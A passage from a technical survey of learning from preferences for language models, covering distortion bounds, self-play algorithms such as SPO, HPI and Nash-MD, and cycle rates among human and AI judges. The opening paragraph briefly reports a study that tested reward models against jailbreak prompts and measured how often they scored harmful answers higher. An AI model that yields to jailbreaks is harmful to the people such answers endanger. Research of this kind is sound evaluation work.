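Mixing criteria can have a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, the model trained on the harmlessness half for 3.7 per cent, and the model trained on both for 25.1 per cent. The figure fell to 13.4 per cent with a model that estimated a distribution of scores for each response and judged the response by a score near the bottom of that distribution,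 which is still one number per response.

### Distortion

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a training method can lose as a result.

In their model, each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response and compares responses through a personal Bradley-Terry model:

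P(y, y′) = σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))).

Here β measures how reliably users choose the response they like better, whereas in earlier sections it was the KL coefficient. If users choose the best possible response over the worst 99 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is calculated for the population that makes this ratio largest, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect.

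The bound for Nash learning has a short proof. As a function of the difference in utility, a user's margin P − 1/2 is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/4. Its average slope between 0 and 1 is lower, at s = σ(β) − 1/2. Because utilities are never negative, it follows that

σ(β(u − u′)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)u − su′.

The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality survives averaging over users and responses. Let U be the average utility of the undefeated policy and U* that of the best permitted policy. The undefeated policy's margin against every permitted policy, including the best one, is at least zero. Hence 0 ≤ (β/4)U − sU*, and

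U*/U ≤ β/(4s).

As β grows, s approaches 1/2 and the bound approaches β/2, which Gölz and colleagues write as (1/2 + o(1))β. For β = 4.6, the bound is 2.34.

No method can guarantee less if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 4.6 and about 2.3 per cent of users assign a utility of 1 to one special response and 0 to all others. The rest assign 0 to the special response and 0.01 to each of the others. Either response is then equally likely to win any comparison, because a few strong preferences cancel many weak ones. No method can identify the special response from the data, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

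Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF picks the Borda winner. The Borda score is not a direct comparison with the best response, so the proof must apply the inequality twice, which squares the bound to about 5.5 for β = 4.6. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations in which RLHF's distortion is at least (1 − o(1))β, about twice that of Nash learning when β is large. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

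The gap can be much wider when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. Suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, D, E and F. One user in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for E and 0 for the others, while everyone else has a utility of 0.1 for D, 0 for E and 1 for F. The average utility of D is 500 times that of E. Both nearly always lose to F, but E wins 0.0245 per cent of the time because of its few supporters, while D wins 0.0223 per cent. If 99.995 per cent of the sampled responses are F, the comparisons with F determine the fitted scores, and E ranks above D.

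Now suppose the reference model gives D and E equal probability and F a vanishingly small probability. The KL limit lets the policy choose freely between D and E but prevents it from choosing F, so RLHF chooses E. An undefeated policy chooses D, which users prefer to E about 73 per cent of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in cases like this can grow exponentially with β. If the developer does not sample the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no bound that depends only on β. Nash learning keeps its original bound in both cases, because the proof requires only that the undefeated policy and its rivals come from the same closed, convex set.

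These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires the comparison data to differ sharply from the reference model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether RLHF can do this badly when the reference model generates the data, which is common.

Distortion is measured against average utility, which is a scalar. If a developer could observe average utility, ordinary reward maximisation would reach a distortion of 1. The result therefore supports preference margins as a more robust way to pursue a scalar goal from limited data, but it does not show that people have goals that a scalar cannot express. Gölz and colleagues add that high average utility is not enough for a diverse population, and they leave fairness to future work.

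### Several criteria at once

A developer could also keep the criteria separate and ask for a policy that no rival beats on any of them, but such a policy may not exist. Suppose a judge always prefers A to B for accuracy and B to A for brevity. Counting ties as half a win, a policy that gives A with probability p and B otherwise beats "always A" on accuracy with probability p/2 and "always B" on brevity with probability (1 − p)/2. The smaller of these is at most 1/4. If the rival had to be chosen first, the policy could copy it and win half the time on both criteria.

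So it matters which side moves first, and the minimax argument for an undefeated policy fails. David Blackwell identified this problem in 1956 for games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. Zhang and colleagues respond with a weaker goal, which they call a maximum entropy Blackwell winner. For each prompt, they score a policy π by

min over k and π′ of [Pₖ(π, π′) + λ KL(π′ ‖ π₀)],

where Pₖ(π, π′) is the probability that π beats π′ on criterion k, and λ > 0 is the rival's price for moving away from the reference model π₀. The best policy has the highest average score over prompts. Without the KL term, a rival that could choose both the criterion and any response might make all policies look equally bad.

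This goal allows for cycles within each criterion and needs no fixed weights. But the policy's weakest criterion determines its score on each prompt, so a badly worded or unimportant criterion can outweigh all the others combined. May's rule has the opposite fault, since it ignores any criterion that the other two outvote.

### Strong minorities and random answers

Majority margins measure how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. If 80 per cent of the students using a chatbot would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an undefeated policy never mentions it. A policy trained by RLHF without a KL penalty never mentions it either, so replacing the reward with a preference margin does not help the students who do want to read about it.

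A developer who wants to account for the intensity of preferences has to measure it, for example by asking for ratings. If including the grant is worth 10 to each low-income student and −1 to everyone else, the average margin in favour is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But when each person's margins are differences in utility, the average margins are additive, so a scalar reward would work just as well. Counting intensity also gives people a reason to exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

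A related objection is that the undefeated policy always gives A even if only 51 per cent of people prefer A to B. Rescaling the margin cannot produce a 51–49 split, because with two responses any positive margin makes "always A" the only undefeated policy. The main alternative, random dictatorship, picks a voter at random and follows that voter's first choice. It gives A 51 per cent of the time and satisfies population-consistency, but it fails composition-consistency and gives some probability to any response that somebody ranks first, however much everyone else dislikes it. A KL penalty can also match the split. With log-odds margins, a uniform reference model and a KL coefficient of 1, both RLHF and the corresponding two-player game give A with probability 0.51.

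When majorities form a cycle, the policy answers at random, and a user may get a response they dislike. In the colour example, Ana, Bob and Carla each get their last choice a third of the time. Brandl and colleagues reply that maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, and never choose an option if everyone prefers another. They cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options and 59 per cent with 50. Language models have many more possible responses, so cycles may matter more for them. Brandl and colleagues also accept that randomising suits repeated, low-stakes choices, such as where colleagues have lunch, better than major elections, so their defence is weaker for someone who asks a chatbot one important question.

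When the developer knows something relevant about the user, the best remedy is to pool fewer people. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, compute a separate equilibrium for each context, which can be a prompt, a task or a user group. They use these equilibria to choose between AI agents, but the same idea applies to choosing between responses. In the population of Munos and colleagues, the pooled policy gives type 1 users y₁ about a third of the time, although they prefer y₂. A policy conditioned on user type would never give them y₁. Similarly, a chatbot trained with either objective could mention the Pell Grant to students who need it if it were given their income.

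## Algorithms that learn from margins, and their convergence proofs

The linear program described earlier finds an undefeated policy exactly, but the developer must know every transition probability and every margin. Training a robot or a language model requires an algorithm that improves a policy step by step from samples of its behaviour. The usual measure of progress is the optimality gap, the largest expected margin by which any rival beats the policy.

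### One learner instead of two

The textbook way to solve a zero-sum game is to let two learners play each other for many rounds. A learner's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have scored over those rounds. If each learner's regret per round tends to zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. With neural networks, this becomes adversarial training, which is often unstable and requires keeping two models in memory.

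Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner is enough when the payoff is a preference margin. Suppose two learners start from the same policy x₁. Playing x against x₁ gives the first learner a payoff of xᵀMx₁ and the second a payoff of −x₁ᵀMx. These are equal by the sign rule, so both learners make the same update. The same holds in every later round, so the developer can drop the second learner.

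The remaining learner plays against its own current policy xₜ, and its payoff in each round is xₜᵀMxₜ = 0. If its regret after T rounds is Reg(T), then for every fixed rival x′

Σₜ x′ᵀMxₜ ≤ Reg(T).

Expected margins are linear, so dividing the rival's total margin by T gives its margin over the average of all the policies so far. The average policy's optimality gap is therefore at most Reg(T)/T. Swamy and colleagues state the bound as 2Reg(T)/T, which comes from adding both players' possible gains. Both bounds apply only to the average policy, not to the final one.

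### Why self-play cycles

Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1995, is the no-regret algorithm behind most of the methods in this section. It multiplies each option's probability by an exponential of its payoff and rescales the results to sum to one:

xₖ₊₁(z) ∝ xₖ(z) exp(η cₖ(z)), where cₖ(z) = Σ xₖ(z′) M(z, z′), summing over z′.

Here η is the learning rate, and cₖ(z) is the expected margin of option z over the current policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues call this quantity the cumulant.

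In the running example with responses A, B and C, suppose the policy starts by giving each a probability of 1/3. The cumulants are −0.033 for A, +0.067 for B and −0.033 for C, so B's probability rises first. With η = 1, one step changes the probabilities to 0.322, 0.356 and 0.322.

When steps are small, a response gains probability whenever its cumulant is positive. A's cumulant is 0.1 x(B) − 0.2 x(C), so A also starts to gain once B is more than twice as common as C, because it then mostly meets B, which it beats. B starts to fall when A is more than three times as common as C, and C recovers when A is more than one and a half times as common as B. C's recovery then helps B, and the cycle repeats. The undefeated policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The three trends reverse at the ratios between these probabilities, so the learner circles around this policy.

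The circle also gets wider. Let x* be the undefeated policy and measure the distance to the current policy by KL(x* ‖ xₖ). One Hedge step changes this distance by

log Σ xₖ(z) exp(η cₖ(z)) − η x*ᵀMxₖ.

The last term is zero here because x* ties with every policy. The first term is positive unless all the cumulants are zero, since the exponential function is convex and the average cumulant under xₖ is zero. The first step in the example raises the distance from 0.0872 to 0.0883, and every later step raises it further.

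The average of the policies still converges. With n options, margins of at most M_max and a suitable learning rate, its optimality gap after K steps is at most 2 M_max √(log n / K). In the running example, this guarantees a gap below 0.01 after about 4,000 steps. But to use the average, a developer must either store all the past policies and pick one at random for each response, or train a new policy to imitate the mixture. Both take a lot of memory or compute for a large language model. If the developer deploys the last policy instead, it may nearly always answer B.

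### SPO

Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimisation (SPO) extends this idea to tasks in which the judge compares whole trajectories. A trajectory's reward is its expected margin over a trajectory from the current policy. In the theoretical version, each possible history has its own copy of Hedge, which chooses the next action. The algorithm outputs a mixture of the T past policies, drawing one before each run and following it to the end.

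With H steps per trajectory, |A| actions and margins measured as 2P − 1, the mixture's optimality gap is at most

8H √(log |A| / T).

For 10 steps and 4 actions, this bound falls below 0.1 only after about 887,000 iterations. The bound is for the worst case, and actual progress may be much faster.

Convergence is faster when there is a clear best policy. If one policy beats every other by more than Δ, and no margin among the others exceeds Δ, the gap after T iterations shrinks in proportion to |Π|/(ΔT), apart from logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of policies. This is much better than 1/√T for large T, but it depends on the number of policies directly instead of through its logarithm. With 100 policies and Δ = 0.2, and ignoring constants, the faster bound drops below the 1/√T bound only after about 54,000 iterations.

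The condition on the other policies is also restrictive. Suppose A beats B by 0.1 and C by 0.05, while B beats C by 0.3. A is the clear winner, but the condition fails because the margin between B and C is too large. Swamy and colleagues also prove a more general version of the result.

The practical, much simpler version of SPO keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories and rewards each new trajectory by its average margin over the queue. It divides that reward equally among the trajectory's steps and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. This division does not change which policy is best against the queue. However, the convergence guarantee no longer applies, because this version returns the policy that does best on validation data rather than the mixture of policies.

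Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model can play nearly the same role if the developer keeps refitting it to comparisons between the current policy's outputs. The average of the policies from repeated rounds of RLHF might then approach an undefeated policy, even while the individual policies cycle.

### Hedged Policy Iteration

SPO's bound grows with the length of a trajectory, so it gives no guarantee for tasks that never end. Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI), which Colaço Carr and colleagues propose for Markov decision contests, is designed for such tasks. HPI runs one copy of Hedge in each state, because running Hedge over all deterministic policies would require a probability for each of the |A|^|S| policies.

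Each copy has to take the later consequences of an action into account, which the cumulant alone does not do. HPI therefore uses marginal values:

Q(s, a) = Σₜ E[c(Sₜ, Aₜ) | S₀ = s, A₀ = a], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Q(s, a) is the expected total of all cumulants if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the current policy. The marginal value of a state, V(s), is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's choice of action. The sum converges because a policy compared with itself ties, so its long-run average cumulant is zero. Convergence also requires the environment to be unichain and aperiodic, where aperiodic means that no policy makes the agent return to states only at fixed intervals.

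In the machine example, suppose M = r − r′ and the current policy always runs the machine slowly. Running it fast looks better at first, with a cumulant of 16/11 compared with 5/11 for slow. But running it fast causes more breakdowns, and a repair has a cumulant of −50/11. When these later steps are included, slow is better, with a marginal value of about +0.41 compared with −0.40 for fast.

HPI starts with equal probabilities for all actions. Each iteration then has three steps:

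1. Compute the policy's occupancy measure x and the cumulants against it.
2. Compute Q(s, a) for every state and action.
3. Multiply the probability of each action a in state s by exp(η Q(s, a)) and rescale.

After K iterations, HPI averages the K occupancy measures and derives a single stationary policy from their average. Averaging the action probabilities would not work because the expected margin is linear in the occupancy measure x but not in the action probabilities.

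The proof uses an identity for the expected margin of a rival π′ over the current policy π:

m(π′, π) = Σ x′(s, a) [Q(s, a) − V(s)],

where x′ is the rival's occupancy measure and Q and V belong to π. Hedge's regret bound limits the total of the bracketed term over all iterations, separately in each state. Weighting the states by the time the rival spends in them gives an optimality gap of at most

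4 M_max τ √(log |A| / K)

for K ≥ log |A| and a suitable learning rate. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, but it can affect τ, which limits how much a policy's early behaviour can differ from its long-run behaviour. In a large environment where policies take a long time to settle, τ may be very large. The theorem's learning rate also depends on τ, which developers will rarely know.

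For large environments, Colaço Carr and colleagues replace the exact quantities with samples and neural networks. They approximate the average policy by training a network to imitate behaviour stored from past iterations. But by default, their implementation skips this step and returns the last policy, which has no convergence guarantee when preferences are cyclic.

### The connection with PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used algorithms for maximising a scalar reward. Its central quantity is the advantage of an action, the amount by which it beats the policy's average choice in that state. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and α its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

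min{ρα, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) α},

where "clip" limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. This removes the incentive to change an action's probability by much more than a fraction ε in one update.

Colaço Carr and colleagues use the same objective in a variant called HPI-Clip, with α = Q(s, a) − V(s) computed from marginal values. If M = r − r′, the cumulant of a state-action pair is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change advantages, so α is the ordinary average-reward advantage and the objective is the same as PPO's. HPI-Clip therefore extends PPO to margins that no reward can express. Their implementation does not match the theory exactly, because it discounts later steps by a factor of 0.99, while the theorem concerns undiscounted averages.

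### Nash-MD and the KL-regularised game

Munos and colleagues want the last policy itself to converge, so that a developer of language models does not have to store the earlier ones. They change the game by charging each player for moving away from the reference model π₀. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, as in RLHF, the first player's payoff is

P(π, π′) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + β KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

This game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas a game without a penalty may have many. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

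π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(P(y, π*)/β) / Z,

where P(y, π*) is the probability that a judge prefers y to a response from π*. IPO has the same formula with a fixed comparator, but here the comparator is the solution itself.

The penalty also changes the answer. In the running example with a uniform reference model:

| KL weight β | A | B | C | Largest margin of any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.366 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
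| 0.01 | 0.487 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.003 |
| no penalty | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, B has the largest share and "always B" beats the policy by 0.022. In general, another policy π can beat it by at most β KL(π ‖ π₀), so only policies far from the reference model π₀ can win by a large margin. This may be acceptable, because a learned preference model is also less reliable that far from π₀.

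Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that includes Hedge. Each update first mixes the current policy with the reference model:

π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − ηβ) π₀(y)^(ηβ).

This is a geometric mixture, because it averages the logarithms of the two probabilities. Nash-MD then takes a Hedge step from the mixture, using the mixture as the opponent as well:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y) exp(η P(y, π̃ₜ)).

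Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ πₜ) + 2η².

Plain Hedge has no shrinking factor like 1 − ηβ, so its small steps away from the equilibrium accumulate. In Nash-MD, the pull towards the reference model reduces the distance to the equilibrium by more than these steps add, provided the learning rate falls over time. With η = 2/(β(t + 2)) at step t, the distance after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)).

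A small β brings the equilibrium closer to an undefeated policy but makes this bound much weaker. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates when β = 0.1 and about 8 million when β = 0.01.

The penalty alone can be enough for convergence. Munos and colleagues note that the last policy also converges in MTPO, an algorithm for multi-turn conversations that takes its steps from the same mixture as Nash-MD but plays against the current policy. However, MTPO's speed depends on the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any response, which is tiny for a language model. Nash-MD uses a different opponent, which removes this dependence from its bound.

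For language models, the practical version draws one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of that policy and the reference model. The reward for the first response is its probability of beating the second, minus 1/2 and minus the KL penalty. This is self-play if the mixture gives the reference model no weight, but if the reference model has all the weight, the opponent is fixed and the objective becomes scalar again.

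### Convergence without a fixed reference

A developer can avoid the penalty's distortion by moving the reference model. After solving the regularised game, the developer makes the solution the new reference and solves the game again. Each round brings the policy closer to every undefeated policy by at least the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. In the running example with β = 0.1, the first round reduces the distance from 0.087 to 0.038.

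This works because the equilibrium formula is a Hedge step whose payoffs come from playing against the new policy instead of the old one. The new policy is unknown before the step, so the extragradient method (1976) approximates it with a trial step. The method measures the payoffs against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those payoffs for the real step. From the uniform policy with η = 1, this reduces the distance from 0.0872 to 0.0861, whereas the ordinary Hedge step increased it. "Optimistic" methods avoid the extra measurement by predicting the next payoffs from recent ones.

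Researchers have since applied these ideas to preference learning. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2025) aims for last-iterate convergence in language models, and *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2026) uses optimistic mirror descent for tasks with several steps. Colaço Carr and colleagues, who cite both papers, caution that the convergence rates in this literature are not directly comparable because the papers define the problem differently.

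### The cost of pairwise feedback

All these bounds are on the number of updates, and they assume that the algorithm can look up or estimate the margins it needs. Scoring eight responses to a prompt takes eight calls to a scalar reward model, while comparing every pair takes 28 calls to a model that reads two responses at a time. Swamy and colleagues also say their method is limited by needing at least two responses per prompt. This matters less for developers who use group-based training, which already samples several responses.

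In control tasks, comparing each of 2,048 state-action pairs in a batch with every member of the batch takes about 4.2 million evaluations of M, or half that with the sign rule. Comparing each pair with a queue of 100 stored pairs instead reduces the number to 204,800 but makes the estimates noisier. These evaluations take little compute if M is a formula, but a lot if each one requires a call to a large model.

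In their 2023 paper on whether RLHF is more difficult than standard reinforcement learning, Wang, Liu and Jin examined how many human judgements learning from preferences requires. If a scalar reward generates the preferences, they show that a learner can estimate the reward from comparisons and then use any standard algorithm that tolerates small reward errors, with few additional human judgements. For the general preferences that Munos and colleagues describe, they reduce the problem to finding an equilibrium of a two-player Markov game with a restricted set of policies. The learner can still use existing algorithms, but these must include methods for solving games.

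### Low-dimensional preference models

A language model can produce far too many responses for a developer to learn the margin of every pair separately. A preference model can use fewer numbers by giving each response a short vector and calculating the margins from the vectors. In two dimensions, a response has a weight w and a value u, and

M(y, y′) = u(y) w(y′) − w(y) u(y′).

This always obeys the sign rule. If every weight is 1, it is a difference between two rewards. If the weights are positive but unequal, it gives the transitive "weighted linear" preferences described earlier. Negative weights allow cycles. The running example's margins result from these numbers:

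| Response | Weight w | Value u |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.2 |
| **B** | 2 | 0.3 |
| **C** | −7 | −1.2 |

For instance, M(C, A) = −1.2 × 1 − (−7) × 0.2 = 0.2. With two numbers per response, a hundred responses would need 200 numbers instead of 4,950 margins. Two dimensions cannot reproduce every possible table of margins, but adding more pairs of dimensions makes the model more flexible.

The General Preference Model applies this idea to language models. A neural network maps each response to a unit vector with 2k entries. The model calculates a two-dimensional margin in each of the k pairs of dimensions, adds these margins with weights that depend on the prompt, and treats the sum as log-odds. The network processes each response only once, and the comparisons then need simple arithmetic, which removes most of the extra computation of pairwise scoring.

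*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses this model with k = 3 and eight responses per prompt. For each pair of dimensions, it calculates each response's average margin over the rest of the group, then rescales the three averages to equal variance before adding them. This is meant to stop one aspect of quality, such as length, from dominating training. But the rescaling also changes the relative weight of the three margins from group to group, so the policy no longer follows the cumulants of one fixed preference margin, and the convergence proofs for SPO and Nash-MD do not cover this method.

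### Learning the margins from comparisons

How many comparisons a learner needs is the subject of Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. They assume that each response has d known features φ(y) and that

P(y, y′) = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where μ is a known function such as the logistic function and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when its rows and columns swap places. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives, the learner samples two responses, and a judge picks one. The game includes a penalty with weight β, which may be the KL divergence or any other strongly convex function. The regret is the total of the optimality gaps, in this regularised game, of the policies the learner chooses for the first player.

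Their main result is that a policy computed from an estimate of Θ has an optimality gap at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. Let e be that error and D the distance between the policy and its strongest rival. If the two were identical, the sign rule would make their expected margin zero under both the true and the estimated Θ. To first order, the error therefore changes the gap by at most a multiple of eD. The penalty also ensures that D² is at most proportional to the gap. Together, these two bounds limit the gap to a multiple of e². Since e² typically falls like 1/t, the gaps add up to roughly log T instead of √T.

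Lee and colleagues analyse two algorithms. Greedy Sampling draws one response from the equilibrium of the current estimate and the other from a policy that explores widely. Explore-Then-Commit explores for a fixed number of rounds, estimates Θ with a penalty that favours matrices of low rank, and then keeps to the resulting equilibrium. In the table, 2r is an upper limit on the rank of the true Θ, C measures how well the exploration policy covers the features, and the bounds leave out constants and, except for (log T)², logarithmic factors:

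| Algorithm | Bound that depends on β | Bound that does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy Sampling** | d⁴ (log T)² / (βC) | d² √(T/C) |
| **Explore-Then-Commit** | √(rT/β) / C² | r^(1/3) T^(2/3) / C^(4/3) |

An earlier bound for the KL penalty, from Wu and colleagues (2025), needs no assumption about coverage but contains the factor e^(9/β). At β = 0.1, that factor is about 10³⁹, whereas the factor 1/β in the new bound is 10.

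The new bounds are still far from practical. C is at most 1/d, so the logarithmic bound for Greedy Sampling grows at least as fast as d⁵, which is 100,000 for ten features. Greedy Sampling's regret also excludes its exploratory responses, although an annotator or user would see them. Both algorithms require the learner to be able to compute the equilibrium for any estimate of Θ, which in a large problem would need an iterative method such as Nash-MD.

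## How often people and AI judges choose intransitively

Learning from pairwise margins takes more data and computation than learning a scalar reward, so it is worthwhile only if real preferences depart from a scalar model. The most visible departure is a cycle.

### Cycles in a single round of choices

In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The order from best to worst was X, Y, Z for intelligence; Y, Z, X for looks; and Z, X, Y for wealth. Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as they would if they picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

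The group had the same cycle. It preferred X to Y by 39 votes to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. Without the 17 students who had this cycle individually, the majority would have ranked the partners Y, X, Z, with Y ahead of X by one vote.

A cycle in one round of choices may still be due to chance. If someone follows a Bradley-Terry model and prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.6 each, they prefer A to C with probability 0.69. When they choose once between each pair, their choices form a cycle 22 per cent of the time, almost as often as coin flips (25 per cent). If the first two probabilities are 0.95, the rate falls to 0.5 per cent. A fixed but noisy ranking therefore produces cycles mainly among options of similar value.

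The direction of the cycles helps to show whether they came from Bradley-Terry noise or the two-out-of-three rule. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds around a cycle multiply to one, so both directions are equally likely whatever scores a person has. All 17 of May's cycles ran in the direction that the two-out-of-three rule predicts. If both directions were equally likely, this would happen in about one in 131,000 experiments. Bradley-Terry noise is therefore a poor explanation, although the experiment does not show how many students would have repeated their cycle.

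Real cycles can also go unnoticed. In the running example (probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7), one choice per pair produces the cycle only 34 per cent of the time, the reverse cycle 2 per cent of the time, and a consistent ranking the other 64 per cent.

### Repeated choices by the same person

In 1969, Amos Tversky tested whether people's choices form stable cycles. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell from $5 to $4. He expected people to overlook small differences in probability and take the larger prize, but to choose the likelier win when the difference was large. Eight people chose between each pair 20 times, and most showed this pattern. But Tversky had selected them from a group of 18 because they showed signs of it in a first session, so his results do not indicate how common such cycles are.

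Twenty repetitions is also a small sample. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles has about a one in four chance of choosing the first at least 12 times out of 20. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a corrected test and found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight people.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a different objection in 2011, that a person's ranking may change from one occasion to the next. Someone who switched equally often between the rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla would reproduce the cycle of colours without ever having a cyclical preference. They reconsidered Tversky's experiment and more than 20 others, and found that many of the datasets fitted a mix of transitive rankings. Summarising the human evidence in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford,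 Bahk and colleagues (2026) similarly write that violations of transitivity are concentrated among options of nearly equal value, and that large ones are rare once a model allows for noise.

This is a stronger defence of people's consistency than of scalar rewards. If someone switches between rankings, their overall choice probabilities can still form a cycle that no scalar reward reproduces, just as pooled votes can. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of rankings to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. About 59 per cent of the comparisons came from a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, 26 per cent from one that protected doctors and executives, and 15 per cent from a third. These are shares of comparisons, so they do not show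 whether people disagreed with each other or switched between rankings themselves.

### Human data for training

Most datasets for training language models contain only one comparison per prompt, too few to reveal a cycle. Disagreement between annotators is easier to measure. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI trained in 2022, agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. If every comparison were equally contested, each annotator would choose the more popular response with a probability of about 0.84. The agreement rate does not distinguish careless answers from lasting differences in taste.

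The rating scale also affects how often choices are intransitive. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, contrasts a five-point scale that includes "about the same" with an eight-point scale that had no neutral option and was used for early versions of the chatbot Claude. On the eight-point scale, an annotator who sees no difference between two answers has to guess, and guesses among three equal answers produce cycles a quarter of the time. Developers then usually reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the preference strengths needed to test additivity.

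### Cycle rates for AI judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge, and they can have it compare the same answers as often as they like. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to compare answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chatbots. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions.

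| Source | Judge | Answers | Non-transitive triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | from models far apart in quality | 4.0% |
| | GPT-4-Turbo | from models of similar quality | 8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | from models far apart in quality | 21.4% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | from models of similar quality | 20.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama-3.1-70B | summaries, judged for coherence | 0.8% |
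| | GPT-4o-mini | summaries, judged for coherence | 1.4% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | summaries, judged for coherence | 2.2% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 | summaries, judged for coherence | 4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | long-form answers | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | long-form answers | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | long-form answers | 15.3% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate doubled when the answers came from similar models, as expected from a noisy ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to the coin-flip rate of 25 per cent in both cases. None of these judges is a current frontier model, and the rates are not directly comparable across studies. For example, *LFQA-HP-1M* treats a triple as untestable if the same answer wins the first two comparisons. If the reported rates exclude such triples, the coin-flip rate for the last three rows is a third instead of a quarter.

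A low average rate of cycles can still affect many prompts. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so Llama's rate of 0.8 per cent means nearly one cycle for every two documents, and a third of the documents contained at least one. Mistral's cycles were more concentrated, with none in half of the documents and 17 of a possible 20 in the worst.

### Position bias and ties

A judge that always picks the answer shown first has no preferences between answers, but its choices can still form a cycle. This happens if A appears first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. When the order within each pair is random, this arrangement or its reverse occurs in a quarter of triples.

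Xu and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For GPT-4-Turbo, this produced 17 to 44 per cent fewer cycles than showing each pair in a random order. They also picked out the instructions for which reversing the order changed none of the three preferences. Fewer than 4 per cent of instructions passed this test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, so position bias probably accounts for most of its cycles. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were less common among the instructions that passed, but still occurred. They suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs of similar answers.

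Allowing the judge to declare a tie increased both position bias and non-transitivity. This may be because a judge can overlook small differences, calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. These judgements violate transitivity without forming a cycle, and a scalar reward can reproduce them if the judge notices only differences above some threshold.

Order effects also complicate the results for newer models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse. They tested seven moral principles at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They took each choice probability directly from the model's output distribution, so sampling noise cannot explain the violations of transitivity.

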